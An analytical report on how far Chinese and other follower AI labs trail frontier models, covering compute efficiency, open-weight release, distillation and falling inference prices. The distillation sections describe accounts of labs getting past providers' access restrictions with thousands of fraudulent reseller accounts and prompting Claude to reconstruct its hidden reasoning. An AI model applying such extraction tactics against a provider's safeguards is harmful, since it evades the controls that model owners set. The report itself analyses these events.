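Original research probably does not help followers more than leaders. Scarce compute pushes followers towards risky ideas for saving it, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones, while leaders may prefer proven methods because their failed training runs cost much more. But research needs compute too. AI companies use more of it for experiments than for training the models they release, and a company with ten times as much can test more ideas, at larger scales. Some inventions, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, save a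 larger share of compute in larger training runs. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

Copying is more promising. When a company shows that something can be done, its competitors know that their own efforts can succeed. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

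The other example is OpenAI's o1. Several developers, including DeepSeek with R1, followed it with reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. If that guess is right, DeepSeek overcame a tenfold disadvantage in compute, at least on some benchmarks. But reasoning was an unusually large advance, and copying an ordinary improvement would save a follower much less compute.

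Copying also takes time. Even a company that understood a new model's methods on release day would need to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. In practice, the follower also has to find out which methods work, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their models and methods, and researchers change jobs in both directions.

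Ho may underrate the advantage followers get from falling input prices. ChinaTalk notes that leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments, which the sellers often offer to others months later for far less. The discount helps only companies that wait, so it passes Ho's test, although nobody has measured how much it saves them.

Ho concludes that training on the outputs of leading models is the one method that clearly helps followers more than leaders, and guesses that it makes up for only part of a tenfold gap. None of the copying methods lets a follower overtake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that unless China moved from imitation to originality it would "forever be a follower", according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*.

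### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training a program to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in a standard image test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falls to chips that do more operations per dollar and better algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result.

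For language models, the standard estimate of the second effect comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates that include post-training, for models released from 2023 to 2025, are much higher, at 16-fold to about 60-fold a year. These are calculated by finding the least compute that any model had used to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index by each date, then measuring how fast that minimum fell.

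The higher estimates are fragile. Depending on the score chosen, the annual fall ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold. Newer models may owe some of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Critics also object to using models such as xAI's Grok 3 as starting points, because Grok 3 used so much compute for its score that almost any successor looks efficient. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowers the highest estimate from 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the lowest at 16-fold. The two sides' expectations are closer than this dispute suggests. One critic's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall, while the analyst behind the high figures expected about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Both thought threefold was too low for companies catching up.

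#### A lab with a tenth of the compute

Suppose the requirement falls threefold a year and a lab has a tenth of the leader's training compute. The lab can match the leader's present model once the requirement has fallen tenfold. After *t* years it has fallen by a factor of 3ᵗ, so

3ᵗ = 10, which gives *t* = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

That is 25 months. If the leader adopts the same improvements and also keeps its compute fixed, by then it can train a model that would take ten times its compute today. The smaller lab will have reached the leader's old level but will still be 25 months behind.

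Better efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. It also raises the performance available for a given investment, which they call the *performance effect*. A new capability therefore reaches the biggest investor first, then mid-sized companies, and eventually individuals, but by then the biggest investor has something better.

The exception is a task with a ceiling on performance. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. Benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond also have ceilings.

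In practice, companies increase their compute over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the smaller lab's compute grows at that rate while the compute requirement falls threefold a year, its effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, and it needs ln 10 / ln 12.3 years, or 11 months, to reach the leader's present level. If the leader's compute grows equally fast, the lag stays at 11 months. The table shows the lag for other rates.

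| Annual fall in the compute needed | Months to catch up, compute fixed | Months to catch up, compute growing 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 11 |
| 16-fold | 10 | 6.6 |
| 60-fold | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Assuming compute grows, the two faster rates give lags of five to seven months, close to what most testers measure. The agreement is partly circular, because those rates are based on how fast companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba caught up, including any help they got from copying. The threefold rate leaves out much of that help. It gives a lag of 13 months when applied to IFP's 16-fold gap instead of a tenfold one, the same as IFP's own estimate of how far behind China would be on compute alone.

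The calculation considers only compute, but other factors matter too. A developer can waste compute, as Ho suspects xAI did with Grok 3 and Grok 4. Leaders also keep some of their methods secret, so followers do not get every improvement immediately. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

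### Why the lag has not grown with the gap

Lambert is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead since mid-2025, given how much more compute their developers have. In Interconnects, he attributes this to the Chinese labs' abundant talent, sufficient compute and skill at keeping pace on well-established benchmarks.

One reason is that the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so even a large change in the gap has a modest effect. In the example with growing compute, doubling the gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds 3.3 months to the lag if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, and two months if it falls 16-fold. Estimates of the lag for a single model have differed by more than that, so testers could easily miss the effect of a doubling.

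An efficiency gain that only followers enjoy is very valuable because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap. If followers become four times as efficient and the leader does not, a 16-fold gap shrinks to fourfold and the lag halves. IFP thinks that training on American models' outputs has recovered about 6.5 of the 13 months, which implies a roughly fourfold gain.

It is also unclear how much the relevant gap has grown. Spending figures cover all of a company's chip use, including answering customers' questions. Heffernan estimates in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026 goes to running models. A company with few customers can devote a larger share of its chips to research and training. Writing in April, before the latest rise in American spending, Ho found that the gap in training compute had widened, though not dramatically. He guessed,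 with low confidence, that the gap in total compute had not changed much.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper on compute efficiency, argued in 2025 that a shortage of chips hurts a country's whole AI industry more than it hurts any single model. On that basis, he expected in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would match American ones that year. They did not, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. But Heim was right that a country can be far behind in compute and still train models that are only months behind.

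Most estimates date models from their public release, so they may miss some of the American lead. A ChinaTalk writer's personal estimate adds two months to the lag because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models in-house for a time, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. If the leading companies are holding models back for longer than they used to, the true lag could have grown while the published estimates stayed the same.

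The lag may grow. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it can rent fewer advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware relays an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind if they also lose access to American models' outputs. Companies train models months before releasing them, so a chip shortage in late 2026 would mostly affect models released in 2027.

### Who publishes weights, and why

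Compute limits how good a model a developer can train, but that model adds to the supply of open-weight models only if the developer publishes its weights. Pilz and colleagues treat publication as bypassing diffusion entirely, because it gives people a model they could not have afforded to train.

Meta has changed its position on open models more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He argued that open models protect users' privacy, that they are safer because many people can inspect them, and that outside developers would help improve Meta's own models. Within two years, Meta was reported to have discussed dropping Llama 4 Behemoth, a large open-weight model, in favour of a closed one, and to be planning to keep its next model, code-named Avocado, closed. Ho notes that Meta then said it would "eventually"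 offer open versions of its new models.

In China, Alibaba has moved further towards closed releases. Baidu had been committed to closed models but published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing the success of DeepSeek's R1.

Companies that trail the leaders have more reason to publish their weights. Few customers will pay a premium for the second-best closed model, but the best downloadable model of its kind attracts attention, which helps a start-up raise money. Publishing also suits a company that is short of chips, because other companies can then run the model for customers it could not serve itself. A company that reaches the frontier has more to lose by giving its model away, so a Chinese developer that caught up might stop publishing.

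Interconnects argues that economics alone determines who supplies open models, however many people want them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and most of the six publish their best models. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble, perhaps before the end of 2026, and their models to be affected three to nine months later. But he thinks someone would replace them. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running one for millions of users, so another company or a government could pay for it.

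For now, the replacements are further behind. On Raschka's index, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trails the frontier by nearly six months, compared with three for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yet each of the American technology giants, including Amazon, has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If Moonshot and the other Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the lag of open models would have been almost twice as long, with no change in anyone's compute.

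## Distillation from leading models

A developer with too little compute to match the leading models can pay to use them and train its own model on their outputs. This is called *distillation*, with the stronger model as the teacher and the weaker one as the student. It is common across the industry, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build rival models. IFP estimates that distillation has roughly halved the lead that compute alone should give American companies, but some people who train open models for a living think it matters much less.

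### Collecting, filtering and training

The follower first needs prompts, which are questions and tasks of the kind its own model should learn to handle. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a dataset has typically held about a million prompts and that getting good ones is often the hardest part.

A program then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the replies. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

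The most valuable part of a reply for distillation is the reasoning behind it, which closed models usually hide. Lambert says followers get the API to reveal the reasoning anyway, and that the replies would be very hard to train on without it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces a reconstruction rather than the original. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) sees no evidence that anyone has obtained the full hidden reasoning.

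Next, the follower filters the replies. In *rejection sampling*, it collects several answers to each question and keeps those that pass a check, such as whether the final number is correct or the program runs. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, describes a small academic case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights.

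The last step is *supervised fine-tuning*, which works like pre-training except that the text the student learns to predict is the teacher's replies.

A follower can also use the teacher model to grade its own model's answers, create practice tasks or clean up existing data. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind.

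### Answers versus probabilities

Distillation originally meant something more specific. Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. At each position, training minimises

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 35%, the student learns that both are reasonable. A saved reply contains only the word the teacher happened to pick. Training on it uses the same formula with p set to 1 for that word and 0 for everything else, so each token carries much less information. Interconnects notes that APIs do not expose what the original method needs.

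A company distilling its own model has the weights, so it also has access to the model's token probabilities. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Alibaba used its two flagship Qwen3 models to train the smaller Qwen3 models. Part of this training used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token in that answer.

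*MOPD* (2026) uses that method to combine several specialist models into one. In its main test, the student closed 91 to 95% of the gap to its teacher in every field. But stable training depended on the teachers and student having the same origin, so a follower might struggle to use this method on a rival's model even with full access to its probabilities.

### What a student can learn

DeepSeek's experiment with R1 gives the clearest picture of what distillation transfers. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI says the method used R1's probabilities, but *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes ordinary fine-tuning on the examples, which another developer could copy with any teacher model whose reasoning it could see. The table gives the percentage of questions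 that R1 and the Qwen students answered correctly.

| Model | Weights in use per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

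R1 has 671 billion weights in total, so even the largest student is about a twentieth of its size. The smallest student still scores 84% on MATH. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The 32-billion-weight student keeps about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the 1.5-billion-weight student keeps 19%.

MATH scores alone give a greatly exaggerated picture of what distillation can do. Epoch AI calculates that distilled students reached their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less pre-training compute, but their GPQA scores with only several times less. A likely reason is that a few billion tokens of worked solutions can teach a model how to solve problems, but science questions also require facts that are mostly missing from those solutions. OpenAI's "mini" models show a similar pattern. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the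 time, yet the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

How much a student model improves also depends on the type of reply it is trained on. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model, with 3 billion weights, on the outputs of three closed models. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score on grade-school word problems from 0.8% to 3.4%, while training on worked solutions raised it to between 52 and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, final answers alone brought its score to 11% and worked solutions to between 12 and 16%, so the reasoning added at most five points. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

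There is less evidence that distillation produces broad gains. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 whose training included distillation, as having outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), however, the 32-billion-weight model beat others with published data and code but only narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3, the model that used six times as many tokens. The smaller Olmo trails Qwen 3 on knowledge, which the paper attributes mainly to Alibaba having distilled its small Qwen models from its largest one. Because both model families were distilled, these results don't show how either would have scored without distillation.

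The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. Those results would fit a model that had copied only some skills. But they could also have other causes, since open models generally trail most on the hardest problems and a developer can choose to leave a subject out, as Moonshot later did with cybersecurity in K3.1 Pro.

### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

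Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is only the start of post-training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks itself and the training program rewards its successes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained this way without first showing it any worked examples.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, mostly for being correct. Its *advantage* is how far it beats the group:

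Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all 16 of a model's answers to a question fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a question with probability *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ chance of at least one success, which is 15% when *p* is 1% and 81% when *p* is 10%. Distillation helps because a student model trained on some good solutions fails less often at the start, so it learns from more of the questions.

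Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the student model's own outputs, so a teacher model's answers cannot replace the student's attempts. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts takes most of the compute in this stage. A follower therefore has to pay for the stage itself, however much it saved earlier.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils, makes the strongest case that followers could manage without a teacher model. It says that a developer can train its model on that model's own correct attempts, though this takes some extra compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this. It scored 75.8% on GPQA, above the 71.5% of the finished R1, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. However, R1-Zero had some outside help, as DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pre-training data included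 many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Developers of fully open models have struggled to improve their students by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller teacher sometimes works better. He thinks distillation still helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead.

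### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agent work, coding, computer use, vision |
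| MiniMax | over 13 million | agent coding, tool use |

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic concludes that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction, but it gives no measurement of how much the data improved any model. In the same announcement, it argues for restricting chip exports, a policy it has long supported.

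Interconnects estimates that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, or 150 to 400 billion in all, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. Interconnects considers that share negligible, but models distilled from R1 learned a great deal from about 4 billion tokens, so the volume alone doesn't make it negligible for a single skill. DeepSeek may also have taken much more from other companies. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs.

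In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. He published no evidence, and Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that this was researchers' main objection. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is good evidence that K3's training data included text from a Claude model, but it doesn't show which one or how much K3 gained from it.

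Fable 5 is unlikely to have been K3's main teacher model, because Anthropic released it only 37 days before K3 came out. Lambert thinks it probably had no effect on K3. MiniMax's switch within a day suggests that Moonshot could have used some Fable 5 data in the final stages, but hardly enough to account for most of K3's ability.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

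The agencies base the "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped them. The advisory says distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper but does not say by how much. It also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models, in which case their dates are wrong.

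China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It correctly said that companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation. Asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly", and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. The ministry's reply does not address the fraudulent accounts. At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments, Reuters reported.

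### How much of the catch-up it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry. But the examples Reuters describes mostly concern small models, so they provide little evidence of what keeps Moonshot or DeepSeek close to the frontier.

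Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, which fits the roughly fourfold saving implied by IFP's estimate. The agreement gives each estimate only limited support, because "several-fold" covers a wide range and Epoch AI's examples involve different kinds of savings. Distillation reduced the training data needed for Olmo 3 and probably the number of weights in OpenAI's mini models.

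Losing access to American models would probably hurt followers less than distillation has helped them, because they would find substitutes. American developers pay human experts billions of dollars to write solutions, and *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese companies could do the same at home. They now use models instead because models are cheaper. They could also distil open-weight models, including one another's. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would affect independent start-ups most, since the big technology companies have plenty of their own data.

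Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that China can "never get ahead" because it distils American models. But a distilled model can surpass the model it was distilled from. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

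A direct test would train one copy of a base model on a closed model's answers and another copy on the best substitutes the same money could buy, such as expert solutions, answers from open-weight teachers or the copy's own filtered attempts. Both copies would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning and be tested on the same held-out benchmarks. Researchers could then convert the difference in scores into months of lag.

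Nobody has published such a test for a model near the frontier. DeepSeek came closest when it found that small models distilled from R1 outperformed those it trained directly with reinforcement learning. But R1 is DeepSeek's own model, and the result may not hold for large models, which can find more correct solutions without a teacher.

A sudden loss of access could serve as a natural experiment if some companies had relied on distillation much more than others, but so far distillers have moved to new accounts or other providers. Anthropic's figures allow a crude comparison. MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet in late April DeepSeek had one of the three best open-weight models and MiniMax did not. This shows only that access to a good teacher is not enough to produce a leading open-weight model, because the comparison covers so few companies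 and there is no count of what they took from OpenAI or Google. Sokhansanj has proposed that CAISI study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, and whether existing open-weight models would serve as teachers just as well.

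## When frontier capability becomes cheap or runs on small hardware

A company can distil its best model into a smaller one and sell similar performance for much less, without publishing any weights. For a buyer who cares mainly about price, this can matter more than the release of a competing open-weight model. The *price lag* is the time between a model first reaching a capability and some model offering it at a given fraction of the original price, such as a tenth. The *hardware lag* starts at the same point and lasts until a model with that capability runs on a given machine, such as a home computer with one gaming graphics card. Only open-weight models can end the hardware lag, because customers cannot install closed ones. Open-weight or closed models can end the price lag, and small closed models often do so first.

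### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token of the cheapest model to reach a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's data, shows how many months passed before another model matched GPT-4's score at a tenth and at a hundredth of that price.

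| Test | Months to a tenth | First model | Months to a hundredth | First model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 12 | Claude 3 Haiku | 14 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | Gemma 2 27B (open) |
| Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | 13 | Llama 3 70B (open) | 14 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

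On the programming test, an updated version of OpenAI's cheaper model matched GPT-4 within three months. On MMLU, the price took almost two years to fall by 99%. Closed models were first in six of the eight cases.

These figures count only the price per token, so they understate the cost of using reasoning models, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) instead calculates the full cost of reaching a given score, including every token the model uses. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At this rate, it falls to a tenth of its starting level in about 11 months (12 × ln 10 / ln 13).

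Epoch AI's main example is far from typical. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's o3 cost $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA-Diamond in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matched that score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year. Luna's list price is $6 per million output tokens, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), so $0.0004 buys fewer than 70 tokens, and Luna must have answered with almost no written reasoning. The comparison's starting point is doubtful because Epoch AI's 2025 data put o3's release in April and only the smaller o3-mini's in January.

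The fall in costs also slows over time. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, costs on the five benchmarks fell by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (less than fivefold a year). The cost fell steadily on some tests, but on others it stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Epoch AI extrapolated its pre-2023 price history, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

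Other researchers find slower declines. *The Price of Progress*, an MIT study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), calculates the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by its token prices at the time. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year from April 2024 to November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks listed token prices across the whole market and adjusts them for each model's benchmark performance. These adjusted prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

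| Source | What it follows | Annual fall | Months to a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | cheapest token price for a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 4 to 13 |
| Roodman | cheapest full cost of a given score | 13-fold | 11 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cheapest full cost of a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 |
| Zhu | all listed token prices, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold | 54 |

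The age of the capability explains much of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold, the same rate as Zhu's. Zhu also found that the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell 37% a year. Several companies already sold models that good at the start of the period, so the steepest part of the fall had probably passed. A buyer waiting for today's frontier capability to get cheap should therefore expect something closer to Roodman's rate than to Zhu's, at least for the first year.

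Zhu's index did not fall in the seven months to July 2026. At its average rate it would have fallen by about 26%, which is outside the 95% interval for those months, so the decline in token prices had at least slowed. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task either, but that test was weak because its token counts all came from mid-2026 and it covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

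All these rates depend on benchmark scores, and companies can train small models towards benchmarks. When Zhu drops six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the estimated annual fall shrinks from 40% to 29% and its uncertainty interval includes zero. The ranking of the models hardly changes, but Zhu's calculation also depends on the gaps between their scores.

### Why small closed models can get there first

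According to Epoch AI, a fixed capability gets cheaper because better training lets a smaller model match an older, larger one, better software and chips lower the cost of each token, and models learn to reason in fewer tokens. To solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold. Both models are closed, and none of these improvements requires published weights.

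Competition also lowers prices. Rival hosts should keep the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it, whereas the owner of a closed model can charge a larger margin and later cut it. Gundlach and colleagues use this difference to separate the causes of falling prices. They found that prices fell slightly faster for closed models than for open ones, which suggests that closed developers' margins shrank. After removing the effect of cheaper chips from the trend for open models, they attribute the remaining threefold annual fall to better algorithms.

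Most of the fall in Zhu's index came when new models entered the market, since companies seldom changed the prices of existing ones. Two of the three largest monthly drops came mostly from OpenAI's smallest models. GPT-4.1 nano and mini accounted for nearly all of the May 2025 drop, and GPT-5 nano and mini for about two-thirds of the September drop. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 was the largest contributor to the third, in February.

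In 2026, a company could match its flagship model on some tasks with a much cheaper one within months. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* compares GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which came out eleven weeks later at a fifth of the price per token. Luna did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks and worse on 14, and it was much worse at recalling details from long documents. For some buyers the price had therefore fallen by 80% in less than three months, while others still had to pay for the flagship. Anthropic made a similar move with Claude Opus 5.5, which it says performs like Claude Fable 5.1 on many tasks. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, less than the earlier Opus 5.

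Tabarrok concludes that open models threaten closed ones less than they seem to, because closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability. Closed models are indeed getting cheaper, but that trend does not show which kind is cheaper at a given time. In November 2025, according to Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models were the cheapest way to reach most low and middling scores on GPQA-Diamond, while closed models were the cheapest way to reach most of the top scores.

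### Price per token and cost per task

Token prices can mislead a buyer in either direction. In its hacking tests, AISI compared the cost of two open-weight models with that of older closed models that performed about as well on short tasks. It calculated cost per task using only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Cost per short task |
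|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 per token, but only 40% as much per task. If the mix of tokens was similar in both tests, GLM-5.2 must have needed about a quarter fewer tokens per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, was 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token but 45 times cheaper per task, so it probably used about 60% more tokens. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so it may have paid different amounts.

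The comparison leaves out tasks that either model sometimes failed, so it doesn't show the cost of failure. If a model costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average, assuming that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones and that the user can spot failures for free. At these prices, GLM-5.2 would remain cheaper than a perfectly reliable Opus 4.6 as long as it succeeded at least 40% of the time. V4 Pro would need to succeed only about once in 45 attempts to be cheaper than Opus 4.5. But checking an unreliable model's work takes time, which can easily cost more than the tokens.

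CAISI found a much smaller advantage for V4 Pro because it compared the model with a cheap closed one. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, which was about as capable overall as V4 Pro. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. Switching to V4 Pro would therefore save a lot of money for someone using an old flagship, but the saving would be modest and uncertain for someone already using a small closed model.

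The token prices that CAISI used help explain why the result varied so much between benchmarks.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text it has already processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Text it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

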